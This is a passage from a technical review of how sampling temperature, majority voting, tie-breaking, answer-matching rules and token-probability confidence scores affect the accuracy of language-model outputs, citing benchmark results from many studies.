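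Stopping early rarely made the models miss problems they could otherwise solve. The main exception was Hi-ToM, a set of 200 questions about what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs. With Qwen3-1.7B, the share of questions with at least one correct sample fell from 55.0 to 42.0 per cent. The most likely explanation is that different temperatures often led to the same wrong answer, although the missing low temperatures may account for some of the loss. Because all the temperatures use the same model, their answers can share its mistakes, so unanimous agreement among them is weaker evidence than unanimous agreement among independent sources.

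### More problems solved, with a perfect checker

Wu and colleagues' main finding is that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME (an American high-school competition with 30 problems a year), the hardest problems in MATH-500, the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and Hi-ToM. They drew 1,024 samples per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy response at temperature 0.0.

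Pooling the samples from all temperatures raised the share of questions with at least one correct sample by an average of 7.3 percentage points, compared with the 1,024 samples at temperature 0.6. The gain ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where the model had already solved 97 per cent of the questions, to 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B on Hi-ToM.

These figures are pass@k, with the answer key acting as a perfect checker, and they don't carry over to voting. For Qwen3-4B, the average accuracy of a single sample was nearly the same at every temperature, and the model solved the additional problems very rarely. One AIME problem asks for the number of zeros of $\sin(7\pi\sin(5x))$ between 0 and $2\pi$. At a temperature of 0.7, 2 of the 1,024 samples solved it, and at 0.9 none did. A checker would find those two samples, but two votes in 1,024 have almost no chance of winning. It isn't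 clear that temperature made the difference on this problem, because if samples at both temperatures were equally likely to be correct, two successes would fall at the same temperature half the time.

The mixture also used about twelve times as many samples as the single temperature it was compared with. Wu and colleagues checked one case with similar numbers of samples, Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. Drawing 13,312 samples at a temperature of 0.7 solved no more problems than drawing 1,024, while spreading the samples over the mixture's temperatures solved two more of the 30. The larger run at 0.7 did produce correct final answers to further problems, but the researchers excluded them as guesses because GPT-5 judged the reasoning invalid. That exclusion is sensible for measuring reasoning ability, but a majority vote counts final answers regardless of the reasoning behind them.

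### Mixed and single settings at the same budget

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (November 2026) made a more thorough comparison at equal budgets in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They tested four open models on programming, mathematics and Hi-ToM, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. From the measured success rates, they calculated the mixture of temperatures with the highest pass@K for each number of samples $K$. Every fixed temperature was about 10 per cent worse than this mixture for at least some values of $K$, but choosing a single temperature separately for each $K$ removed most of the difference. Spreading samples evenly over the temperature range did slightly worse than tuning a single temperature, but is a reasonable choice when tuning is impractical.

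An example with two problems helps explain why mixing adds so little. In *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) imagine that one setting solves problem A 10 per cent of the time and problem B 1 per cent, while another setting does the reverse. Ten samples at one setting give an average pass@10 of 37.3 per cent, and five samples at each give 43.8 per cent. Orly and colleagues add a compromise temperature that is ideal for neither problem but works tolerably for both. If it solves each of them 6 per cent of the time, ten samples at that temperature give 46.1 per cent, more than the mixture does.

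Mixing temperatures helps only if, roughly, each problem's success rate at its best temperature is more than twice its rate at the compromise temperature. Orly and colleagues found that this is uncommon. A problem's success rate usually has a single peak as temperature changes, and the ranges in which different problems reach at least half their peak rate overlap considerably, even for hard problems. Tuning a single temperature for $K$ samples gives most of the remaining benefit, because only problems that need roughly $K$ samples are sensitive to the choice. The model solves much easier problems at almost any temperature and fails on much harder ones whatever the temperature.

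Mixtures can gain much more when they include different models. Zhang and colleagues spread samples evenly over configurations that combined three models, including GPT-4o, with temperatures from 0 to 1.6 and two programming languages. On LiveCodeBench, eight samples from this mixture solved 73.3 per cent of the problems, while the best single configuration solved 57.3 per cent with eight samples and 70.2 per cent with 512. On LiveBench, which covers mathematics, reasoning, language and data analysis, the even mixture scored 59.0 per cent with eight samples, below the best single configuration's 65.2 per cent. A mixture tuned on training problems reached 67.0 per cent. When the researchers restricted the tuned mixture to one model, so that only temperature could vary, it did no better than the best single configuration.

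Mixing temperatures should be less useful for a vote than for pass@k. With a perfect checker, a sample from an unsuitable temperature is only wasted, but in a vote it can add to a wrong answer's count. This expectation is theoretical, and there are very few direct tests of it. Orly and colleagues left methods other than pass@k to future work. No published study seems to have pooled votes from several temperatures, or from several top-p values, and compared the result with a vote at the best single value using the same number of samples.

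The closest test varies the temperature within each response. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) attached a small network to Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct that picks a temperature for every token. They trained it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by rewarding temperature choices that led to correct answers. The method is meant to sample freely where several continuations would work and stay close to greedy decoding where a mistake would do more harm. A vote over eight such responses was right 87.95 per cent of the time, compared with 87.46 per cent at the best fixed temperature. The difference is about six questions out of 1,319 and could be chance. The method also required extra training, which an ordinary pooled vote does not.

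### Choosing one temperature for a vote

If a well-chosen single temperature does about as well as a mixture, the practical problem is finding that temperature. The best temperature for a vote is generally higher than the best one for a single response. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports that raising the temperature lowered the accuracy of single samples but raised the accuracy of a vote with enough samples for the result to stabilize, often up to about 1.0. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower, because a small vote cancels out fewer of the errors that a high temperature introduces.

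Normally, finding the best temperature requires a set of questions with known answers. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, developed a method called TURN that needs only the questions. It uses the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. For the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 in the first section's example, it is 0.44 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.83 at 1.

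Entropy averaged over whole responses rises slowly with temperature at first, then sharply. Du and colleagues checked whether the sharp rise came directly from temperature flattening the probabilities. They made the model follow its own greedy text while they measured entropy at the higher temperatures, and the entropy stayed low. The sharp rise therefore comes from the sampled text. At a high temperature, the model occasionally picks a poor token, which spreads probability over more possible continuations and makes further poor tokens more likely.

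TURN sets the temperature at the start of this jump. It picks questions at random, generates one response to each at temperatures spaced 0.1 apart, and averages the token entropies at each temperature. It then takes the logarithm of the averages and finds the lowest temperature at which the curve begins to bend upwards, which Du and colleagues call the entropy turning point. They use this temperature for majority voting and add 0.1 for tasks with a checker, where one good sample is enough.

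They tested TURN on 13 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 competition problems from the MATH dataset and votes over 128 samples. TURN picked temperatures between 0.6 and 1.1. For 12 of the 13 models, accuracy at the chosen temperature was within two points of the best they found by trying many temperatures. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, for which TURN chose 0.6 and the best setting was 0.3. Forty trial questions were enough to set the temperature for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an average loss of 0.2 points.

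| Temperature for every model | Average loss against the best temperature |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 points |
| 0.3 | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1.0 point |
| 0.7 | 0.8 points |
| 0.9 | 3.1 points |
| 1.1 | 7.2 points |
| Chosen by TURN | 0.3 points |

TURN's advantage over using a temperature of 0.7 everywhere was only half a point. If a default is this close to the best, pooling settings to guard against a bad one gains little, and a pool spread evenly from 0.1 to 1.1 would take many of its votes from temperatures that did badly. But the default doesn't suit every model. Models with extra training on mathematics worked well at higher temperatures, and Du and colleagues suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for them and 0.5 to 0.7 for general models. The models tested are fairly old and small, and the mathematics tests used top-k sampling with $k=20$, which removes many of the poor tokens that a high temperature would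 otherwise let through. The numbers may not apply to newer models or to sampling without top-k.

### Other ways to vary the samples

Temperature and related settings control variety only indirectly, and random draws often repeat the same opening or even the same complete response. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random draws with a search that never produces the same response twice. The method first generates the greedy response and records every position where a rule such as top-p leaves more than one token available. It then goes back to the most probable untried alternative, switches to that token and continues greedily, repeating the process until it has enough responses. New responses reuse the beginnings of old ones, so the model also generates fewer tokens.

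With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, votes over eight responses to GSM8K questions gave these results:

| How the responses were generated | Accuracy of an eight-response vote |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 31.6% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.6 | 41.3% |
| Sampling with top-p and top-k | 38.7% |
| Sampling with min-p | 39.0% |
| Search with top-p and top-k | 44.4% |
| Search with min-p | 44.0% |

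Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. Each row uses one setting, so the table doesn't test mixtures. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 gained 9.7 points, more than any change of truncation rule, and the search added another 3 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the best search result was only about a third of a point above sampling at 0.6.

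The search probably does better partly because it begins with the greedy response. A vote over two random samples is only as accurate as one sample, which was 29.6 per cent at temperature 0.6, while two responses from the search reached 34.8 per cent. The search also gives each distinct response one vote, however improbable the response is. An answer can therefore win because many slightly different responses reach it, whereas in ordinary sampling it wins because the model gives it often. The theorem that a vote converges to the model's most frequent answer therefore doesn't apply to the search.

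Response length is another feature that varies between samples. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, use it to weight the votes, on the grounds that longer chains of reasoning are more often wrong. This doesn't create any new variety, since the samples come from one configuration as usual. If $l$ is a response's length in standard deviations above or below the mean, its vote has the weight

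$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1 l)}}$$

with $w_0=0$ and $w_1=-1$ at the start. A response one standard deviation shorter than average then counts for 0.73 of a vote, and one that is one standard deviation longer counts for 0.27. Two short responses that agree, with a total weight of 1.46, therefore beat three long ones with 0.81.

After each question, the method adjusts the two numbers so that length better predicts which responses agree with the ordinary majority. It needs no answer key, but it treats the majority as correct, so it also learns from questions the majority gets wrong. In tests on three sets of models and benchmarks, it was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote by an average of 1.8 points with 16 samples, 1.9 points with 4 and 5.7 points with 10.

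The 5.7-point gain is probably an overestimate. The plain-vote results in that comparison, and in the one with 16 samples, came from earlier papers, so differences in prompts or answer checking could contribute to the gain. With the small model OLMo-2-7B on MATH, accuracy was 54.2 per cent, against 42.5 for the plain vote, which is a surprisingly large difference for reweighting ten votes. In a separate test with two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Parascandolo and colleagues drew 20 responses per question themselves and took votes over 3 to 10 of them. Length weighting beat the plain vote at every size for both models. This makes a real benefit more credible, although the test covered only 90 competition problems.

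### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found that combining repeated runs improved accuracy even at temperature 0, where the runs should in theory be identical. They used GPT-5.4 as a judge on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,753 questions, each with four responses, one of which is the best. The model scored every response from 1 to 10, and its judgement counted as correct if the best response scored highest. Combining eight runs raised accuracy from 72.5 to 77.1 per cent at temperature 0 and from 71.7 to 81.5 per cent at temperature 1.0. Single-run accuracy was about the same at all the temperatures they tried, so the larger gain at 1.0 came from the greater variety among the eight runs.

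This study averaged the eight scores instead of taking a vote. An average can use small differences that a vote would discard. If one response scores 7, 7 and 8 and another scores 7, 7 and 6, the most common score is 7 for both, but their averages are 7.3 and 6.7. Lail and Markham also counted any tie for first place as an error. At temperature 1.0, eight runs reduced ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent of the questions. This 15.9-point drop is larger than the 9.8-point gain in accuracy, so breaking ties could account for much or possibly all of the gain. A majority vote over answers to ordinary questions might improve accuracy much less.

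The result at temperature 0 confirms that the runs differed, since eight identical runs would have had the same average as one. Lail and Markham attribute this to rounding differences on graphics processors and to the lack of a fixed random seed, but they didn't test either explanation. They also note that the hosting service can change the deployed model version without notice. Whatever the cause, a user can't rely on a hosted model to give the same result twice at temperature 0, and a single run may not show all of the model's uncertainty.

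GPT-5.4 accepted a temperature setting in these tests because the researchers had switched off its reasoning. The newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let users vary the temperature, so pooling votes across temperatures is mainly an option for models with downloadable weights. Users of hosted models can still vary the prompt or add a second model. Varying the prompt may not help much by itself, since shuffling the prompt's examples helped far less than random sampling did in the original self-consistency experiments.

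## Counting the votes and breaking ties

Turning samples into one answer takes five steps, however the samples were drawn: extracting each sample's answer, merging answers that mean the same thing, handling samples with no answer, counting, and breaking any tie. Every step except counting involves a choice that can change the winning answer. These choices can change a benchmark score by tens of points when many samples lack a clear answer, but they hardly affect it when nearly every sample has one.

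### One set of samples, several winners

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1/2, and the prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box. Eight invented samples end as follows:

| Sample | Ending |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, in a box |
| 2 | 1/2, in a box |
| 3 | 0.5, in a box |
| 4 | 1/4, in a box |
| 5 | "The answer is 1/2", without a box |
| 6, 7 and 8 | No answer, because the response hit its length limit |

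The result depends on how the program counts them:

| Answers the program reads | 1/2 and 0.5 merged? | Samples with no answer | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed only | No | Dropped | 1/4: 2, 1/2: 1, 0.5: 1 | 1/4 |
| Boxed only | Yes | Dropped | 1/4: 2, 1/2: 2 | Tie |
| All | No | Dropped | 1/4: 2, 1/2: 2, 0.5: 1 | Tie |
| All | Yes | Dropped | 1/2: 3, 1/4: 2 | 1/2 |
| All | Yes | One shared label | 1/2: 3, none: 3, 1/4: 2 | Tie |
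| All | No | One shared label | none: 3, 1/4: 2, 1/2: 2, 0.5: 1 | No answer |

The strictest program returns the wrong answer, while a more lenient one returns the right answer from the same text. The lenient program does better here only because the extra votes it recovers are correct. On another question, it could recover votes for a wrong answer.

### Deciding which answers match

Gui and colleagues measured how extraction and merging affect nine-vote accuracy on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model, scored 54.9 per cent when a mathematical parser read the answers. It scored 37.4 per cent when the program took only the last boxed expression, exactly as written, because 36.5 per cent of the samples had no usable box. For a further-trained version of the model, only 1.3 per cent of samples had no usable box, and accuracy under the two rules differed by about 0.1 percentage points.

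Even the better parser counted some equivalent answers as different. On one problem, it split the vote between 11/2, which four samples gave, and 5.5, which nine gave. To measure how much such splits lowered accuracy, Gui and colleagues used the answer key to merge all the correct forms on each question. Accuracy rose by 0.84 points for the base model and 0.04 for the other model. These figures may overstate the benefit, since a real merging rule has no answer key and would also merge different forms of the same wrong answer.

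Papers differ in which answers they treat as the same. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares GSM8K answers as numbers, so 64 and 64.0 match. For the harder MATH problems, it mostly compares cleaned-up text, which merges different ways of typesetting the fraction 1/2 but keeps 1/2 and 0.5 separate. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) simplifies expressions with SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, before comparing them. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) cleans up the formatting, then compares numbers within a tolerance, lists and matrices element by element, and finally algebraic expressions. It rewrites an equation such as $x=y$ as $x-y=0$ so that different arrangements can match.

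A rule can also merge answers that should stay separate. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* lets numbers match if they differ by a factor of 100, so that 0.5 can match 50 per cent, but this could also merge 5 with 500 when only one of them is right. A tolerance can make the groups depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. For example, if numbers within 2 per cent of each other match, 100 matches 101.5 and 101.5 matches 103, but 100 doesn't match 103.

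### Samples with no answer

A program can drop samples without an answer, give each one its own label, or give them all the same label. With separate labels, as in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), missing answers aren't counted together, so they can't win as a group. The winner is usually the same as when the program drops those samples, but its vote share is lower. In the example, three votes for 1/2 are 60 per cent of the five answers but only 37.5 per cent of the eight samples, which matters if the program requires a minimum vote share.

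Giving all invalid outputs a shared label is riskier than dropping them. On SuperGPQA and GPQA Diamond, where missing answers were rare, Gui and colleagues found that the shared label changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. On an older collection of reasoning tasks, 22.6 per cent of the outputs had no valid answer. The largest change there was for Vicuna-13B, an early open model, on a two-option sarcasm-recognition test. Its nine-vote accuracy was 68.3 per cent when the program dropped invalid outputs and 19.2 per cent when they shared a label. Bahuguna found that one of the scripts for the GPQA study similarly counted "unparseable" as an answer. On one question, 33 of 65 samples had that label, enough to outvote every real answer.

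Reported accuracy also depends on whether missing answers count as wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 samples finish and 60 of those are correct. Dropping the other 20 gives a single-sample accuracy of 75 per cent, while counting them as wrong gives 60. If 8 of the 20 would have been correct with a higher length limit, accuracy at that higher limit would be 68 per cent. Dropping unfinished samples therefore overstates the model's ability if they tend to come from harder questions. Counting them as wrong understates it, but correctly describes what a user gets at the original limit.

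Longer responses are more likely to hit the token limit, so unfinished samples are not a random selection. When Bahuguna tried to repeat part of the GPQA study with a second model, 29 per cent of the samples reached the limit of 6,144 tokens. A trial on eight questions had suggested that none would, but responses to the other questions were 1.7 times as long. Bahuguna did not score the results because the scores would have covered only the responses short enough to finish. He recommends publishing every accuracy figure with the share of samples that contained an answer.

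*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes responses that its parser can't read. In a manual check of 500 responses, the parser succeeded on 98.7 per cent. The failures mostly contained contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. The paper justifies the exclusion by arguing that the model is at fault, not the parser. But that is a better reason to count these responses as wrong, since excluding them makes the model look more accurate. The choice makes little difference here because it affects only 1.3 per cent of responses.

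### Rules for breaking ties

In the second row of the table of results, 1/4 and 1/2 have two votes each. Common tie rules would give these results:

| Rule | Answer returned | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1/4 or 1/2, equally likely | The result can change when the count is repeated |
| First to appear | 1/4 | Depends on the order of the samples |
| Alphabetical | 1/2 | Favours some labels over others |
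| Smallest number | 1/4 | Favours small answers |
| Draw more samples | Whichever answer pulls ahead | Costs more, with no fixed limit |
| Return no answer | None | Leaves the question unanswered |
| Higher confidence | Depends on the scores | Only as good as the confidence score |

Breaking a tie by choosing the answer that appears first is as fair as choosing at random if all the samples come from one decoding configuration and stay in the order the program requested them. Each tied answer is then equally likely to come first. The method is unfair if the program lists samples in the order they finish, which favours short responses, or puts all the low-temperature samples first. Alphabetical order is fair only if the correct answer is as likely to come before a tied wrong answer as after it. An evaluator can avoid random tie-breaking by awarding partial credit, as Gui and colleagues do.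 A correct answer tied with one other gets half credit, and one tied with two others gets a third.

Drawing another sample only when there is a tie can be efficient. On a yes-or-no question where each sample is right 60 per cent of the time, four votes with random tie-breaking are right 64.8 per cent of the time. They tie 35 per cent of the time, and a fifth vote can change the result only in those cases. Drawing it only for ties therefore gives the five-vote accuracy of 68.3 per cent with an average of 4.35 samples. If each sample is right only 40 per cent of the time, breaking ties with an extra vote is less accurate than breaking them at random.

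Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, note that it may be impractical to keep querying a model until a tie breaks, and describe a random choice as only slightly inferior. Their own system returns no answer when the vote ties. Abstaining makes sense in medicine and other fields where a person can take over, but it leaves unanswered some tied questions that a random choice would have got right.

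A system can also use confidence only to break ties, which leaves its answers to all other questions unchanged. This limits both the harm from a bad confidence score and the benefit from a good one. If 6 per cent of questions have two-way ties, even a perfect score could raise accuracy by at most 3 percentage points over choosing between the tied answers at random.

### How often ties happen

Ties are most common with few samples, an even number of votes and two answers of similar probability. For a yes-or-no question, the chance of a tie is:

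| Votes | Each sample right 50% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48% | 18% |
| 4 | 38% | 35% | 5% |
| 8 | 27% | 23% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 20% | 14% | less than 0.01% |
| 64 | 10% | 3% | practically 0 |

Ties between two answers become rarer with more votes because the gap between their counts tends to grow. If one answer is more likely, its expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, and ties soon become rare. If both are equally likely, the gap still tends to widen by chance, but only with the square root of the number of votes, so ties decline slowly. An odd number of votes prevents a tie between two answers, but dropping a sample with no answer can make the number even. With three or more possible answers, an odd number of votes can also produce a tie, as five votes did in the third row of the example.

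Open-ended questions can produce ties even with many samples, probably because the answers are so scattered that the leading answer gets few votes. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined votes over 50 samples from GPT-4.1. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number, 7.5 per cent of the votes tied, compared with 0.8 per cent on the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond. Their program chose the smallest tied answer.

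### How much the tie rule matters

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) checked the effect of tie rules on Video-Holmes, a set of 1,837 six-option questions about videos. With 16 samples per question, 49 votes (2.7 per cent) tied. The program chose whichever tied answer appeared first. Alphabetical order would have given a different answer on 26 of them, so switching to it could have changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

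With eight samples, ties were more common, at 6.3 per cent on Video-Holmes and 4.0 per cent on another video test, MLVU-Test. The study mainly compared voting with a second model that rewatches the video and picks one of the sampled answers. The researchers repeated six comparisons involving a weak second model under three tie rules and two scoring methods. The vote was significantly more accurate in all 36 results, but changing the tie rule shifted its lead by up to 1.23 points. They therefore don't rank results that differ by less than about 1.2 points. This is sensible because voting over eight samples gained only 3.3 points over a single sample on Video-Holmes.

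In the GPQA study, ties were even rarer. With all the samples counted, Qwen had 5 ties among the 198 questions and Llama had 2. Bahuguna had described the tie-breaking as random, then discovered that the code used alphabetical order. The published accuracy for Qwen was 36.9 per cent, and the average over 5,000 repetitions with random tie-breaking was 37.3 per cent. Bahuguna calls this difference, about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, a third-decimal effect. Individual repetitions ranged from 36.2 to 38.3 per cent, a variation that partial credit would remove. That 2.1-point range is wide compared with the 2.7 points that Qwen gained from voting.

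### Free-form answers and code

Two summaries or programs almost never match exactly, so counting identical answers would leave each with one vote. For code, the voting procedure can instead run all the sampled programs on the same inputs, group those that produce the same outputs, and return one from the largest group.

For other text, the model itself can choose the answer. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put eight responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the most consistent one. With PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, this came within a point of an ordinary vote on two mathematics benchmarks. On database queries, it scored 45.5 per cent without running any code, against 45.6 per cent for grouping queries by their output. On open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions,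 67.7 per cent of the answers PaLM 2-L selected were rated truthful, against 62.1 per cent with greedy decoding. But accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 responses, perhaps because the model miscounted them or handled the longer prompt poorly.

Another option is to measure how similar the responses are. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of responses $i$ and $j$, the program returns the response with the highest average

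$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_{ij}$$

When $s_{ij}$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is an ordinary majority vote. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (2023) instead measures the overlap between the words in the responses, and reports gains on both code and text. Word overlap takes little compute, but it can be high for two solutions that give different final numbers.

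In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2026) use learned embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a response's meaning. They add six trained tokens to the end of each response and compare the model's internal values at those tokens. The table gives average results for two Llama models with ten responses per question. "In majority" is how often the chosen response gave the most common answer, averaged over short-answer and free-form tasks.

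| Method | 8B: short-answer accuracy | 8B: in majority | 70B: short-answer accuracy | 70B: in majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 64.3% | 74.9% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| Exact vote | 72.2% | – | 82.7% | – |
| Model picks | 67.7% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| Word overlap | 70.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 86.6% |
| Learned embeddings | 72.3% | 93.0% | 82.6% | 97.3% |

The smaller model was poor at picking the most consistent response, so this method doesn't match exact voting for every model. Asking the model to pick also added 7 to 10 per cent to the running time, while the embeddings added less than 1 per cent. The embeddings had an advantage on the short-answer tasks, because Oh and Lee trained them on data from four of the six tasks. Finding the majority didn't always help on code. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the 70B model solved 82.3 per cent both with a single response and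 with embeddings, but only 79.9 per cent when it picked a response itself.

In *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025), Wang, Du and colleagues generate several chains of reasoning separately, then combine them to write a single answer. For each token of the answer, they average the next-token logits from all the chains, choose one token and append it to every chain. On AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, this method was more accurate than a majority vote in 12 of 18 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

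The results on code were mixed. Merging two chains raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench from 24.1 to 31.7 per cent, but merging eight lowered its accuracy over the whole benchmark from 57.1 to 53.2 per cent. The best number of chains varied between models. The main reported gains use the settings that scored best on the test itself, so they probably overstate what a user would get. The effect on web research agents varied even more. On one benchmark, merging eight chains raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 50.4 to 57.6 per cent but lowered a 3-billion-parameter agent's from 26.4 to 5.4 per cent, probably because most of the smaller agent's chains were poor.

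## What confidence scores measure and why they mislead

Majority voting ignores the probability the model assigned to each response. Confidence scores use this information, and they can break a tie or replace the vote. Most of them are better at identifying questions that a model usually gets right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. That is a problem when choosing among samples, because all the candidates answer the same question.

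### Scores computed from token probabilities

The simplest score is the probability of the response itself, but it penalises length, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90 per cent, has a total probability of about 0.003 per cent. For one twice as long, the total is less than one in a billion. The length-normalised response probability corrects for this by taking the $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens:

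$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i)\right]^{1/n}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i)\right)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of the $i$th token given the question and the tokens before it. Both responses then score 0.9. Perplexity is 1 divided by this score, so the response with the lowest perplexity also has the highest average log-probability and the highest normalised probability.

Other scores also use the probabilities of tokens the model didn't write. At a given position, let $p_0$ be the probability of the most probable token, $p_1$ that of the second most probable, and so on, and let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the logits of the top two. The table gives each score's formula for one position and its value for two invented distributions over three tokens. The probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 per cent in A, and 90, 9.9 and 0.1 per cent in B.

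| Score | Formula for one position | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (lower is more confident) | $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$ | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Maximum log-probability | $\log p_0$ | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Self-certainty, with $K=3$ | $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\log p_j$ | 2.03 | 3.11 |
| Logit gap, with $k=2$ | $\log p_0-\log p_k=z_0-z_k$ | 2.89 | 6.80 |

A response's score is usually the average of its tokens' scores. Maximum log-probability is the same for A and B because it depends only on the top token. Entropy differs little because it weights each token's log-probability by that token's probability, so very improbable tokens hardly count. Self-certainty weights all $K$ tokens equally, and the logit gap compares the top token with a low-ranked one, so both depend heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

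Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, defined self-certainty over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens, as the distance from a distribution in which all of them are equally likely:

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_j\right)$$

The version in the table, from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), drops the constant $\log V$ and uses only the $K$ most probable tokens. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues set $K$ to 20 and measured the logit gap between the top token and the twentieth. An advantage of the logit gap is that recalculating it at another temperature divides every gap by the same number, so the ranking of responses doesn't change.

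The answer-token margin ignores the reasoning and looks only at the position of the final answer. If the model writes option $a$, the margin is

$$\log p(a)-\max_{b\neq a}\log p(b)$$

where $b$ runs over the other options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A margin of 10 nats means that the model was 22,000 times more likely to write that option than the next best one. The margin is easiest to use on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

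### Scores from asking the model

A program can also ask the model to judge its own response. For stated confidence, the model writes a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100. For P(True), the program asks for a 0 or a 1 and uses the probability of the token "1" as the score. If that probability is 0.7 for one response and 0.95 for another, the model would write "1" both times under greedy decoding, but the P(True) scores would still be 0.7 and 0.95.

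Stated confidence is the only one of these eight scores that doesn't need token probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return those probabilities, but according to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can when reasoning is switched off. Even then, the programming library a developer uses to call the model may block them. AI SDK, for example, lists token log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 and later models and removes the setting from requests.

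Even a service that returns token probabilities may return only a few. The service Bahuguna used for the GPQA study gave probabilities for the five most probable tokens at each position. That was enough to measure the answer-token margin for 97 per cent of the samples, but would not be enough to measure the gap to the twentieth token or self-certainty over the whole vocabulary.

### Ranking questions and ranking answers

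Zhou and colleagues give an example of a confidence score that separates a question the model usually gets right from one it usually gets wrong, but cannot distinguish correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The model answers each of two questions ten times. On the first, nine responses are correct and all ten have a confidence score of 1. On the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0.

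The usual measure of how well a score separates correct from incorrect responses is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals

$$\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-)$$

where $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct response and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen incorrect one. Pooling the 20 responses gives ten correct and ten incorrect ones, which form 100 pairs. The correct response has the higher score in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the incorrect one is higher in the last. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.9, which looks excellent. Within either question all the scores are equal, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

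Within-question discrimination is this AUROC calculated separately for each question that has both correct and incorrect responses, then averaged. For cross-question discrimination, Zhou and colleagues compare each question's average score $\bar S_q$ with its share of correct responses $\hat r_q$:

$$\Pr(\bar S_q>\bar S_{q'}\mid \hat r_q>\hat r_{q'})+\tfrac12\Pr(\bar S_q=\bar S_{q'}\mid \hat r_q>\hat r_{q'})$$

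This is the chance that, of two questions with different accuracy, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. In the example it is 1, because the only pair of questions is in the right order.

Good calibration doesn't solve the problem. A score is calibrated if, for example, responses with a score of 0.8 are correct 80 per cent of the time. Changing the scores in the example from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 would make them perfectly calibrated, but they would still be useless for choosing among the responses to either question.

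### The best-calibrated score was the least useful

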